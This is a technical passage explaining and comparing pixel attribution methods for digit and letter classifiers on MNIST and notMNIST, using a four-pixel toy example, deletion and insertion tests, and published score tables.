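# Testing Pixel Attribution Methods on MNIST and notMNIST: Do the Highlighted Pixels Decide the Label?

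## The two datasets, the maps, and four meanings of "responsible"

Pixel attribution is a way of explaining the output of an image classifier, a program that gives an image one label from a fixed set. An attribution method computes a score for each pixel in an image, which represents how much that pixel contributed to the classifier's score for one label, called the explained label. The explained label is usually the one the classifier chose. Together, the pixel scores form an attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap, which software usually displays as a coloured overlay.

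People want such maps because most image classifiers are neural networks, and nobody can tell from a network's internal numbers why it produced a given label. For the same reason, there is no answer key to check the maps against, which the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* calls "the big issue with all of these methods". *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) adds that when a map looks wrong, an observer can't easily tell whether the method failed or the classifier used strange pixels. Much testing therefore starts on images simple enough that a person can follow what happens to each stroke.

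### Digits and letters

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, 0 to 9, with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. LeCun, Cortes and Burges built it from scans held by NIST, the US standards institute, as they describe in *The MNIST Database*. They shrank each black-and-white digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, which produced grey levels along the edges of the strokes, and then centred it by its centre of mass in a 28 by 28 frame. Each image therefore has 784 pixels, with values from 0 (background) to 255 (ink). *The MNIST Database* describes 0 as white, but attribution studies usually display the digits as white ink on black, so a "black" pixel in those studies is an empty one.

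Half the training digits come from a NIST collection written by Census Bureau employees and half from one written by high-school students, and no writer appears in both the training and test sets. The first 5,000 test images are cleaner and easier than the last 5,000, so scoring maps on only the first thousand test images means scoring them on easy ones.

Yaroslav Bulatov made notMNIST in 2011 as a harder dataset in the same format as MNIST. Its ten classes are the letters A to J, taken from publicly available computer fonts, so the characters are printed, not handwritten. The original release has a hand-cleaned part of about 19,000 images and an uncleaned part of about 500,000. Bulatov estimated that roughly 0.5% of the labels in the small part and 6.5% in the large part are wrong, or about 95 and 32,500 labels, by counting how often his own reading of a letter differed from the character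 code in the font file. A later repackaging by randall-lab, on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, copies MNIST's split of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Bulatov's first classifier got about 89% of the letters right, while the same approach got 98% on MNIST. Users have since reported around 98% on notMNIST with convolutional networks, the standard type of neural network for images.

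Wrong labels complicate several attribution tests, which compare the map for the correct label with the map for a complementary label, meaning any other label. In the uncleaned part of notMNIST, about one image in fifteen is labeled incorrectly.

Why use such small images at all? Cohen, Afshar and colleagues (2017), in *EMNIST*, put MNIST's popularity down partly to an intuitive task, a small size and easy access. For testing maps there are further reasons. A digit fits into 400 of the 784 pixels, so at least 384 pixels of every image are empty, and black is a natural stand-in for "nothing here". Blanking each pixel in turn takes only 784 extra runs of the classifier. A person can see at once that an 8 with its left side missing looks like a 3. And classifiers are very good at the task. The error rates that LeCun and colleagues list run from 12% for a plain linear classifier down to 0.23%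 for a committee of 35 convolutional networks, so incompetence at the task is seldom the explanation for a strange map. (A network can of course be right for odd reasons.)

Almost all the published evidence on attribution maps for small characters comes from MNIST. There seems to be no attribution study centred on notMNIST. Printed letters have serifs, even strokes and near-identical copies across fonts, and it is not known whether any of these features change how a method performs.

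### A classifier with four pixels

A toy case shows the differences between methods better than a real digit, because every number in it is easy to check. Take an image with four pixels, each with a value between 0 (empty) and 1 (full ink). Pixels a and b lie on the bar of a 7. Pixel c lies on the stem, which a 7 shares with a 1. Pixel d is a spot that a 7 leaves blank. The classifier has two labels, "7" and "1", and computes a score for each:

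s7 = 2·max(a, b) + c − 3d

s1 = 1 + c

The term max(a, b) is the larger of the two values, so ink on either bar pixel earns the full 2 points and ink on the other adds nothing. To turn scores into probabilities the classifier uses the softmax, a standard formula that raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. With two labels it reduces to

P("7") = 1 / (1 + e^−(s7 − s1))

A clean 7 has a = b = c = 1 and d = 0, so s7 = 3, s1 = 2, and the probability of "7" is 0.731. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, s7 − s1 = 2·max(a, b) − 3d − 1, in which pixel c cancels out. On an entirely black image, s7 = 0 and s1 = 1, so the classifier labels it "1", again with probability 0.731.

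### How the methods make a map

The simplest method takes the gradient, which measures how steeply the score would rise or fall with a tiny change in each pixel. For s7 the slope is 1 at c and −3 at d, so the blank spot at d gets the value with the largest magnitude on the map. That is correct, since a drop of ink at d would lower the score for "7" more than a drop anywhere else would raise it. But the gradient describes the effect of changing the image. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) uses a car detector to explain the distinction. A gradient shows what would make the image more or less of a car, while the more basic question is what makes it a car.

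The gradient has no single value at a and b, so software has to choose one by convention. Adding ink to a alone raises s7 with a slope of 2, but removing ink from a alone doesn't change s7, because b keeps the maximum where it was. Montavon and colleagues use this function, the maximum of two inputs, to show that gradient-based maps change abruptly where the inputs are equal, as they are in the clean 7.

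Some gradient maps square the slopes or drop their signs. Other methods keep signed scores. A positive score is usually read as evidence for the label and a negative score as evidence against it, as in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015).

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the pixel's value. Pixel d now gets 0 because it is empty, and pixel c gets 1. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) explain this step with two investments, one returning 1.05 per dollar and the other 10. The gradient ranks the second investment higher, which is right for deciding where to put the next dollar. But if the investor has 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second, the first contributed 105,000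 dollars to the final capital and the second 10,000.

Multiplying by the pixel's value amounts to comparing the image with a black one. Other methods make that comparison explicit and call the reference image the baseline, the image or pixel value that stands for "no information". The choice affects the scores, and black is the usual one for MNIST. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, fades the image in from the baseline along a straight line and averages the gradient on the way:

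score of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

Here x is the image, x′ the baseline and S the score for the explained label. In practice, a program takes 20 to 300 steps. The pixel scores add up to S(x) − S(x′), which for s7 on the clean 7 is 3 − 0. On this image, a and b stay equal throughout the fade, so the gradient is never defined. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, show that the scores for networks containing a maximum match those for smooth approximations of those networks. A smooth approximation treats a and b alike, so each gets a score of 1.

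Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and works backwards. At each layer it divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, roughly in proportion to their contributions, and keeps the total constant down to the pixels. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints, so there are many versions. The original rule for a maximum gives all the relevance to the larger input, but on the clean 7 the inputs tie. Montavon and colleagues recommend a proportional split, which gives a and b 1 each. Ancona and colleagues prove that one common version of LRP is the same as gradient times input in networks built only from rectified linear units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise.

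DeepLIFT also works backwards, but it uses differences between two runs of the network. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, run the network on the image and on a reference input, compare every neuron's activation in the two runs, and pass the difference in the output back to the pixels. They wanted to address a failure they call saturation, in which two inputs are present but either alone would be enough, so the gradient is zero and removing one input has no effect. The bar of the toy 7 is nearly the same case. They left open the question of how best to handle a maximum.

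Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the network. It replaces a pixel with the baseline value and records how far the score falls. Replacing a or b alone leaves the score s7 at 3, while replacing c lowers it to 2. One-pixel occlusion therefore credits only c, the one inked pixel that doesn't help distinguish a 7 from a 1. A patch covering both a and b would lower s7 by 2. Ancona and colleagues show on photographs how much patch size changes the map.

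Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among cooperating players. For pixels, the method starts from the baseline, restores the pixels one at a time, records how much each adds to the score, and averages over every possible order. Whichever of a and b comes first adds 2 and the other adds 0, so each averages 1. Pixel c always adds 1 and d always adds 0. Four pixels have 24 orders, but 784 pixels have too many to try, so programs average over a sample of them.

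Learned-mask methods produce a map by searching for a set of pixels to cover or keep. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) describes one version, Meaningful Perturbation, which looks for a small mask that lowers the score as much as possible. Others look for the fewest pixels that keep the label. On the clean 7, removing the label requires covering both a and b, while keeping it requires showing only one of them.

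These are the scores for the clean 7, with a black baseline wherever the method uses one:

| Method and what it explains | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of s7 | undefined | undefined | 1 | −3 |
| Gradient times input, s7 | undefined | undefined | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, s7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One-pixel occlusion, s7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley values, s7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
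| One-pixel occlusion, s7 − s1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values, s7 − s1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Even integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree after a small change in the input. If b drops from 1 to 0.99, integrated gradients assigns all 2 points to a and none to b, while the Shapley values change only slightly, to 1.01 and 0.99. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case with a minimum instead of a maximum, and concede that preferring one result to the other is "somewhat subjective".

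The toy classifier probably exaggerates how much attribution methods disagree. When Shrikumar and colleagues compared methods on MNIST, integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which they took as a sign that saturation is uncommon there. Still, methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

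### What "responsible" can mean

Sundararajan and colleagues write that attribution could pick out the pixels that were "responsible" for an image classifier's chosen label. "Responsible" has at least four meanings here, and each gives a different answer for the toy 7.

A pixel may be responsible in the sense that it is necessary, meaning that the label fails without it. No single inked pixel of the clean 7 is necessary, since blanking any one of them leaves the probability at exactly 0.731. The bar as a whole is necessary, because removing a and b drops the probability to 0.269. The emptiness of d is also necessary, because full ink there would cut the probability to 0.119. Yet every method in the table that compares the image with black gives d a zero, because d is already black. Deletion tests, which remove the highest-scoring pixels first and track the label's probability, come closest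 to this meaning.

Responsibility can also mean sufficiency, where a set of pixels is enough for the label by itself. Pixel a is enough, and so is b, as long as the missing pixels count as black. Insertion tests, which restore pixels to a baseline image, tend to measure sufficiency. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) distinguishes between showing a smallest set of inputs that settles the class and showing all the inputs that carry relevant information. A map that colours only a achieves the first goal but not the second, because it leaves out b, the other half of the bar. Few methods come with a statement of which goal their scores reflect.

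A third meaning treats the score as a sum, and a pixel's responsibility is the share it added. Shapley values and integrated gradients are designed to compute these shares, and on s7 they give each pixel in the bar and the stem 1 point.

The last meaning is contrast, where the responsible pixels are those that separate this label from a rival. The stem gets no credit because it adds the same amount to the scores for "7" and "1". Shrikumar and colleagues note that adding a fixed amount to every score leaves the softmax unchanged, and they suggest subtracting from each pixel's contribution its average contribution over all labels. With two labels, this reduces c's contribution from 1 to 0 and leaves a and b with 0.5 each.

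Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the methods they study can produce scores that serve all these purposes at once unless the model behaves linearly. They require the scores of any group of pixels to add up to the change in output when the whole group is removed. The bar is a case where one number per pixel cannot meet this requirement. Removing a changes s7 by 0, removing b changes it by 0, and removing both changes it by 2, so the two scores would each have to be 0 and also sum to 2.

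A classifier picks a label by comparing scores, so I think a test of whether the highlighted pixels decide the label should include contrast.

A map of s7 alone can colour pixels, like the stem, that had no part in the choice. Comparing s7 with a rival digit's score addresses this, but the result depends on which of the nine rivals is used, because the pixels that separate a 7 from a 1 may not be the ones that separate it from a 9.

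### Faithful maps and plausible maps

Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the classifier computes. Plausibility is how well it matches what a person thinks the evidence is. The two can easily differ. Most people would say that a 7 consists of a bar and a stem, so they would find a map that colours a, b and c plausible. But a faithful map of the choice between "7" and "1" leaves the stem dark because both digits have it, so the map seems to miss half the digit.

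Plausibility is also different from readability, since a map can match or contradict what people expect whether it is simple or complicated. Samek and colleagues measure readability by the heatmap's file size, on the theory that less information is easier to take in. For one photograph classifier, maps from patch occlusion averaged about 700 bytes and maps from integrated gradients about 5,800.

Choosing the best map by eye rewards plausibility. Ancona and colleagues warn that people favour methods whose maps are close to what they expect over methods that may follow the network more closely. Schwenke and Atzmueller call this habit a confirmation bias. A network may have found a valid way of recognising a digit that no person would think of.

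In an example from Ancona and colleagues, integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty middle of an MNIST zero, and one-pixel occlusion did not. Integrated gradients can do this only where the background value differs from the baseline value. The high scores do not make it the better method, even though a person would name the hole as the mark of a zero. When Ancona and colleagues set the highest-scoring pixels to zero one after another, following the occlusion map changed the network's output more at first, and following integrated gradients changed it more only after about 20 pixels.

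## Removing and restoring pixels: the model as its own judge

Ancona and colleagues settled the case of the hollow zero by erasing pixels and watching the network's output, rather than by looking more closely at the two maps. A statement about which pixels a classifier uses is also a prediction about what happens when those pixels change, and the prediction is easy to check because anyone can run the classifier on any image.

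The best argument for testing maps this way is that the alternatives can reward a map for matching what a person would highlight rather than what the model used. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a network that detects cows by the grass around them. A map that colours the grass is correct for that network, but a test that compares the map with a person's outline of the cow will mark it wrong. The same problem arises with digits. The blank area on the left of a 3 separates it from an 8, and Bach and colleagues found high scores there, so they refused to grade their maps by whether the scores fell on the ink. A map that colours exactly the ink of a 3 would get full marks on such a test without showing why the digit isn't an 8.

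Testing on the classifier also requires no annotators. Most of the tests use only a ranking of the pixels, so they can compare methods whose scores are not otherwise comparable.

### Flipping the pixels of a digit

Bach and colleagues introduced the test called pixel-flipping in 2015, to check the maps that LRP makes for MNIST. It works as follows:

1. Rescale the image so that −1 means an empty pixel and 1 means full ink.
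2. Compute the attribution map for the digit's true label and sort the pixels by score, highest first.
3. Multiply the first batch of pixels by −1, which turns ink into background and background into ink.
4. Run the network on the altered image and record its output for the true label.
5. Flip the next batch and repeat.

In the worked examples, each batch was 1% of the image, or about eight pixels. This rule suits MNIST because nearly all its pixels are close to black or white. Pixels in photographs have no natural opposite, and Bach and colleagues point out that a grey box hides a flower but not a grey road.

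The network had three hidden layers of 1,296 rectified linear units and reached 99.2% accuracy after a million training steps. Its training images included digits shifted by up to four pixels and digits with 10% salt-and-pepper noise, meaning scattered pixels forced to an extreme value. These noisy digits are fairly close to the digits with scattered pixels altered, which weakens critics' objection that the classifier was never trained on anything like them.

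On about a thousand 3s and a thousand 4s, flipping the highest-scoring pixels first made the output for the true label fall sharply. The output also fell fast when only background pixels could be flipped, and the altered 3s turned into 8s. This supports the decision not to grade maps by how well they match the digit's strokes. Flipping the pixels with scores nearest zero first made the output fall very slowly. The pattern held on average over all ten digits. The researchers also computed the map of a 3 for the label "8" and flipped the pixels that counted most strongly against that label. At some stages the network labeled the result an 8. Doing the same to 4s with the label "9" produced what the paper calls "a noisy blob on top of a stick", and the output for "9" rose only moderately.

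This is decent evidence that LRP separates pixels that matter from pixels that don't. The experiment only compared different parts of LRP's own maps, so it doesn't show that LRP does this better than other methods. Bach and colleagues called the analysis "semi-quantitative" and admitted that digits probably favour their method a little, because people and networks are more likely to agree about digits than about natural scenes.

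### From a curve to a number

Comparing methods takes a single number per map. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended pixel-flipping to colour photographs under the name region perturbation. A map gives an ordered list of locations r₁, r₂, …, r_L, with the highest-scoring first. A function g destroys the information at one location, and the test applies it again and again:

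x⁽⁰⁾ = x,  x⁽ᵏ⁾ = g(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, rₖ)

The score is the average drop in the classifier's output f over all the steps, averaged again over the images. The paper calls it the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · mean over images of Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [ f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ]

A larger AOPC is better. In the experiments, g filled blocks of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, on the assumption that a region is relevant if replacing it arbitrarily lowers the score. LRP had the largest AOPC on three collections of photographs, and on one of them plain gradients did worse than a random order.

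This order of removal is called most relevant first. The opposite order, least relevant first, removes the lowest-scoring pixels first. With a good map, the output then stays high for as long as possible.

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the pair of tests that is now most common. Deletion sets pixels to zero, highest attribution first, and records the probability of the explained label after each step. Insertion starts from an uninformative image and puts the original pixels back in the same order. If p₀, p₁, …, pₙ are the probabilities along either curve, the area under it is

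area = (1/n) · Σₖ₌₁ⁿ (pₖ₋₁ + pₖ)/2

Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better. Deletion and AOPC contain nearly the same information, since AOPC is the starting output minus the average height of the deletion curve.

Choosing what to put in place of missing pixels is hard. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may label an oval patch of pixels on a plain canvas as a balloon, whatever the patch contains, so they begin insertion from a blurred copy of the photograph. They don't use blur for deletion, because a good classifier can reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings. The two tests therefore differ in what replaces the missing pixels as well as in direction, so a disagreement between them is harder to interpret. Petsiuk and colleagues report scores only for photographs.

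If the same filling is used, removing the least relevant pixels first produces the same images as inserting the most relevant pixels first, but in reverse order. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) notes that results from one test can therefore be converted into results for the other, and reports only the two removal orders for that reason.

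### The curves on four pixels

The toy classifier makes all this concrete. On the clean 7, the probability of "7" is 0.731 as long as a or b has ink, and 0.269 once both are black. With black as the filling for both tests, three orders give these curves:

| Order | Removing pixels | Deletion area | Restoring pixels | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 0.731, 0.731, 0.269, 0.269, 0.269 | 0.442 | 0.269, 0.731, 0.731, 0.731, 0.731 | 0.673 |
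| c, a, b, d | 0.731, 0.731, 0.731, 0.269, 0.269 | 0.558 | 0.269, 0.269, 0.731, 0.731, 0.731 | 0.558 |
| a, c, b, d | 0.731, 0.731, 0.731, 0.269, 0.269 | 0.558 | 0.269, 0.731, 0.731, 0.731, 0.731 | 0.673 |

The first order is the best possible on both tests. One-pixel occlusion of s7 gives the second, with ties broken alphabetically. The second order puts the stem first, so it wastes one step when pixels are removed and one when they are restored. Here the tests work as their supporters want, by penalising a map for highlighting a pixel that played no part in the decision.

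How ties are broken can matter a lot, though. Integrated gradients for s7 gives a, b and c one point each. Breaking the tie alphabetically gives a deletion area of 0.442, while putting c first gives 0.558 for the same map.

The third order, which puts one bar pixel first and the other after the stem, is perfect for insertion because one bar pixel is enough to bring the "7" back. For deletion it is no better than occlusion's order, because the label doesn't change until the second bar pixel is removed. *Interpreting Interpretations* (Wang, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) uses almost the same function, the maximum of two inputs with a third input that has no effect. It shows that a map that ranks a sufficient input first can get the same deletion score as one that ranks the useless input first. The paper therefore scores necessity and sufficiency separately, and in its experiments on photographs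 no method was best at both.

The two tests can also disagree because they favour different kinds of map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues that deletion favours sharp maps, because removing a few well-chosen regions lowers the score quickly, while insertion favours spread-out maps, because the classifier needs detail from many parts of the image before it recognises anything. The paper prefers deletion because its first steps stay close to the original image. That preference is reasonable, but the third order in the table shows that insertion is not redundant.

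Neither test can detect the blank spot d when the filling is black, so a map that ranks d first wastes its first step. The order d, a, b, c has a deletion area of 0.558. Pixel-flipping instead fills d with ink, which lowers the probability of "7" more than erasing the whole bar does. A map that ranks d first therefore does badly on black-filled deletion and well on pixel-flipping, although the classifier and the map are the same in both tests. More than half of every MNIST image is empty, so the choice of filling determines whether a test can detect the effect of most pixels.

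### When the size of a score matters

All the tests so far use only the order of the pixels. Wang and colleagues show the limitation with the function 2x₁ + x₂. Any map that ranks x₁ above x₂ gets the same area, even one that gives x₁ a hundred times the score of x₂ when the right ratio is two to one. If people are going to read a colour scale as a scale of importance, tests should also check the sizes of the scores.

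Ancona and colleagues do this with sensitivity-n, their name for the rule that a group's scores must add up to the effect of removing the group, applied to every set of n pixels:

Σ_{i in set} Rᵢ = S(x) − S(x with the set at zero)

The researchers measure how closely each method follows the rule. For each image, they draw 100 random sets of n pixels, compute both sides of the equation for each set, and take the correlation between the two sides. They repeat this for n from one pixel up to about 80% of the image and average the results over a thousand images.

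The calculation is small enough to do in full for the toy classifier. The scores for s7 are (0, 0, 1, 0) from one-pixel occlusion and (1, 1, 1, 0) from integrated gradients, and these are the correlations over all possible sets:

| Pixels removed together | One-pixel occlusion | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| 3 | −0.17 | 0.87 |

Occlusion perfectly predicts the effect of removing a single pixel, because that effect is the pixel's score. It fails on larger sets of pixels because it gives the bar a score of zero.

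Real networks showed a similar but weaker pattern. On MNIST, Ancona and colleagues tested two kinds of network with four activation functions each. Occlusion's correlation started out perfect and declined steadily as n grew, though on simple models it stayed fairly high for medium-sized sets. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT better captured the joint effect of many pixels, and they agreed so closely that Ancona and colleagues recommend DeepLIFT as a faster substitute on networks without multiplicative connections. The version of LRP they tested failed with sigmoid and softplus, the two activation functions that don't output zero for an input of zero. The experiment explains why the curves for the hollow zero cross, since occlusion finds the few pixels that matter most individually and integrated gradients finds groups that matter together.

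Yeh and colleagues proposed a related measure in 2019, called infidelity. It also compares the change a map predicts with the change that occurs, but it averages the squared error over random perturbations instead of taking a correlation:

infidelity = E[ ( Σᵢ Iᵢφᵢ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ]

Here I is the random amount subtracted from each pixel and φᵢ is the pixel's score per unit of change. Lower infidelity is better. Doubling every score changes the infidelity but not the correlation, so infidelity also tests the size of the scores. The two measures can also rank methods differently. If the perturbation blanks a random pair of pixels in the toy 7, both maps have an infidelity of 0.67, even though their correlations are 0.24 and 0.73. Occlusion has one large error, on the pair a and b, and integrated gradients has four small ones, but the squared errors happen to add up to the same total.

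A poor result on either measure may mean that the map is bad, or, as with the bar of the toy 7, that no list of single-pixel scores could have done well.

### Keeping a few pixels and randomising the rest

A different approach drops the sum and starts from a definition of relevance. According to *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019), a set of pixels is relevant if the classifier's score stays nearly constant when those pixels keep their values and all the others become random. The distortion of a set is the expected squared change in the score. The smallest set that keeps the distortion below a limit ε defines the rate:

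R(ε) = min { size of set : distortion of set ≤ ε }

The terms come from data compression, where a short description of a signal is good if the signal can be accurately reconstructed from it. The paper proves that finding the smallest set is extremely hard in the worst case, and that no efficient algorithm can find even a good approximation unless some widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are false. Its own method, RDE, is therefore a heuristic. It gives each pixel a relevance between 0 and 1, estimates how the randomness spreads through the network's layers, and adjusts the relevances to make both the distortion and the sum of the relevances small.

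Random filling changes the answer for the toy 7. Suppose each pixel outside the chosen set becomes 0 or 1 with equal chance, and take the probability of "7" as the score. With nothing kept, the distortion is 0.231. Keeping a lowers it only to 0.187, and keeping c doesn't lower it. Keeping d, the blank spot, lowers it to 0.053, and keeping both a and d lowers it to zero. So the smallest fully sufficient set is one bar pixel and one empty pixel. Black-filled insertion identifies the bar pixel but can't identify the empty one, because it leaves d empty whether or not d is kept.

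To compare methods on MNIST, the researchers used an insertion test that started from a completely random image. They restored the original pixels in order of relevance and averaged the distortion over many random starts. The classifier was a convolutional network with 99% accuracy. They compared RDE with methods including LRP, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), SHAP (which approximates Shapley values) and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the image). Distortion fell fastest when pixels were restored in RDE's order. On an example 6, RDE's maps highlighted an area near the top that distinguishes the digit from a 0 or an 8.

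The result is less impressive than it sounds, because RDE searches for low distortion and the test measures distortion. But the experiment does show that, despite the hardness proof, a heuristic search can find smaller sets of pixels on MNIST than the standard methods do.

### Scores on MNIST

Published tables of deletion and insertion scores for MNIST are few, and they describe small networks from several years ago. The most useful is in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022), which introduces a method called EVA. EVA computes a guaranteed limit on how far any small change to the image could push a rival label ahead. It then repeats the computation with one part of the image frozen, and that part's score is the difference. The table covers nine methods on a fully connected network, averaged over 500 test images:

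| Method | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) | Correlation (high is good) | Robustness (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (unsigned) | 0.193 | 0.633 | 0.378 | 0.071 |
| Gradient times input | 0.222 | 0.611 | 0.107 | 0.074 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.185 | 0.621 | 0.331 | 0.070 |
| VarGrad | 0.207 | 0.555 | 0.216 | 0.077 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.209 | 0.615 | 0.108 | 0.074 |
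| Occlusion | 0.247 | 0.545 | 0.137 | 0.082 |
| RISE | 0.248 | 0.558 | 0.133 | 0.093 |
| Greedy-AS | 0.260 | 0.497 | 0.110 | 0.061 |
| EVA | 0.089 | 0.736 | 0.428 | 0.069 |

The correlation column reports a variant of sensitivity-n that removes 20% of the pixels at a time. The robustness column gives the size of the smallest change to the highest-ranked pixels that flips the label. VarGrad takes the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the image instead of the average. RISE, from Petsiuk and colleagues, hides random parts of the image thousands of times and averages the masks, weighting each by the probability the model gives the label when that mask is applied.

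EVA has the best score in three columns by a wide margin. It scored the cells of a 12-by-12 grid instead of single pixels, so following its ranking removes small blocks, which is a good way to erase a stroke whose pixels provide redundant evidence. But this can't fully explain EVA's lead, because occlusion used patches of 4 by 4 pixels and still ranked near the bottom.

More surprisingly, the plain gradient beats integrated gradients in every column. One likely reason is that this experiment replaced pixels with random grey values, so removing a blank pixel usually adds ink. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all compare the image with black, so they give a blank pixel little or no credit of its own. The gradient, SmoothGrad, VarGrad and EVA can give it a lot, and all four have lower deletion areas than any of the methods that compare with black. Greedy-AS, which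 builds up a set of pixels by looking for small changes that flip the label, is the exception, with the worst area in the table.

A second set of results supports this reading. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) used black as the filling for deletion and averaged over 100 MNIST images. RISE, second from last for deletion in the other table, here shared first place:

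| Method | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.388 | 0.807 |
| LRP | 0.120 | 0.976 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.126 | 0.973 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.120 | 0.976 |
| RISE | 0.120 | 0.978 |

The networks differed as well as the filling, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filling. The scores also leave little room to separate good methods, because with ten digits a deletion area of 0.120 is close to what guessing would produce, and an insertion area of 0.978 is close to the maximum. LIME is clearly worse than the rest, and the other four are too close to rank. The identical scores for LRP and DeepLIFT are probably not a coincidence, since Ancona and colleagues prove that the two methods coincide when the baseline is zero, the network has no additive constants and its activation functions pass through zero.

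No comparable table seems to exist for notMNIST. Many of its fonts have strokes far thicker than a pen line, so single pixels presumably matter even less there than in handwriting. One-pixel occlusion should therefore degrade the most, though nobody appears to have tested this.

### Training on the test

If a low deletion area and a high insertion area make a map good, we could search directly for a map that has them. But a tiny change in the pixel scores usually leaves their order unchanged, so the areas don't change either, and the gradient needed for training is zero. Two papers from 2026 avoid this problem by making the sorting step smooth.

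Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, train a second network, the explainer, to produce maps for a fixed classifier. They replace the strict ranking of pixels with a table of soft assignments, in which a pixel can be mostly first and partly second. The masks built from this table are also soft, so the training signal can pass from the classifier's output back to the explainer. The loss is the deletion area minus the insertion area, plus a small penalty on isolated peaks. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, add random noise to the scores, keep the k highest-ranked pixels for a random k, and fill the rest with black, blur or noise. They reward their explainer, Ra-NEM, for the probability that remains.

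Both methods work on photographs. Ra-NEM's insertion area minus its deletion area averaged 0.494 over four classifiers, against 0.455 for the best competing method, which ran on only three of them. Ra-NEM came first on three classifiers and fifth on the other. AHA, the explainer from *Learn to Rank*, reached a deletion area of 0.138 on the paper's main classifier, slightly better than the 0.142 of its strongest competitor, TIS, which removes sets of image patches. TIS did better on insertion, with an area of 0.638, but three extra training steps on each test image brought AHA to 0.649 for insertion and 0.122 for deletion.

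Møller and colleagues also derive a formula in which the insertion area determines the deletion area when both tests use the same filling, so that training on one is enough. But the formula describes a deletion curve that removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, which is insertion run backwards, so it doesn't apply to the usual deletion test. In the toy example, the orders a, b, c, d and a, c, b, d have the same insertion area (0.673) but different deletion areas (0.442 and 0.558).

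A good score still proves something about the classifier even if the method was trained to achieve it. If erasing the first 5% of the pixels in a ranking destroys the label, that is a fact about the classifier, whether a formula, a search or a lucky guess produced the ranking. For the toy 7, a search through all 24 orders would correctly put the bar first.

But such a search would also find four orders with perfect scores on both tests, and two of them put the stem ahead of the blank spot. With black filling, the areas don't show which of the two matters. Ordinary methods use some other principle where the test leaves a question open, while a method based only on the test would answer such questions correctly only by chance.

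The score also stops being independent evidence when a method is trained on deletion, because doing well shows only that the training worked. A good deletion score counts for more if the method was designed for some other purpose. Measures outside the training target give fairer evidence, and here the results are mixed. Møller and colleagues report that Ra-NEM needs to alter fewer pixels than two rivals to change the predicted label, though this measure is closely related to deletion. Ra-NEM also passed a check that its maps change when the classifier's weights are randomised. For AHA, Schinagl and colleagues include two measures that multiply the image by the map and record the change in the classifier's confidence. On the main classifier, TIS beat AHA on both, even after the extra steps. On a second classifier, the refined AHA won one of the two.

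A clearer warning comes from MNIST results that predate both papers. In the nine-method table, Greedy-AS has the best robustness score but the worst deletion and insertion scores. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* attributes the high robustness score to Greedy-AS choosing its pixels with the same attack algorithm that the robustness test uses. That tuning did not help it on deletion and insertion, which also test faithfulness.

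The most serious risk is that a trained explainer finds weaknesses in the classifier instead of evidence in the image. Schinagl and colleagues warn that training on single pixels would be prone to overfitting, because the explainer could exploit fine-grained artefacts that disrupt a particular architecture. The resulting map would have an excellent deletion score and would be faithful in the narrow sense that removing those pixels lowers the output, but it would not show why the classifier assigned the label. They therefore train on blocks, using grids that range from 7 by 7 to 28 by 28 regions per photograph. On an MNIST digit, which is 28 by 28 pixels, each block in the finest grid would be a single pixel, so that grid would offer no protection. The coarsest grid would use blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, large enough to cover the gap that separates some 4s from 9s. Neither paper reports a test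 on MNIST.

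## Turning one character into another

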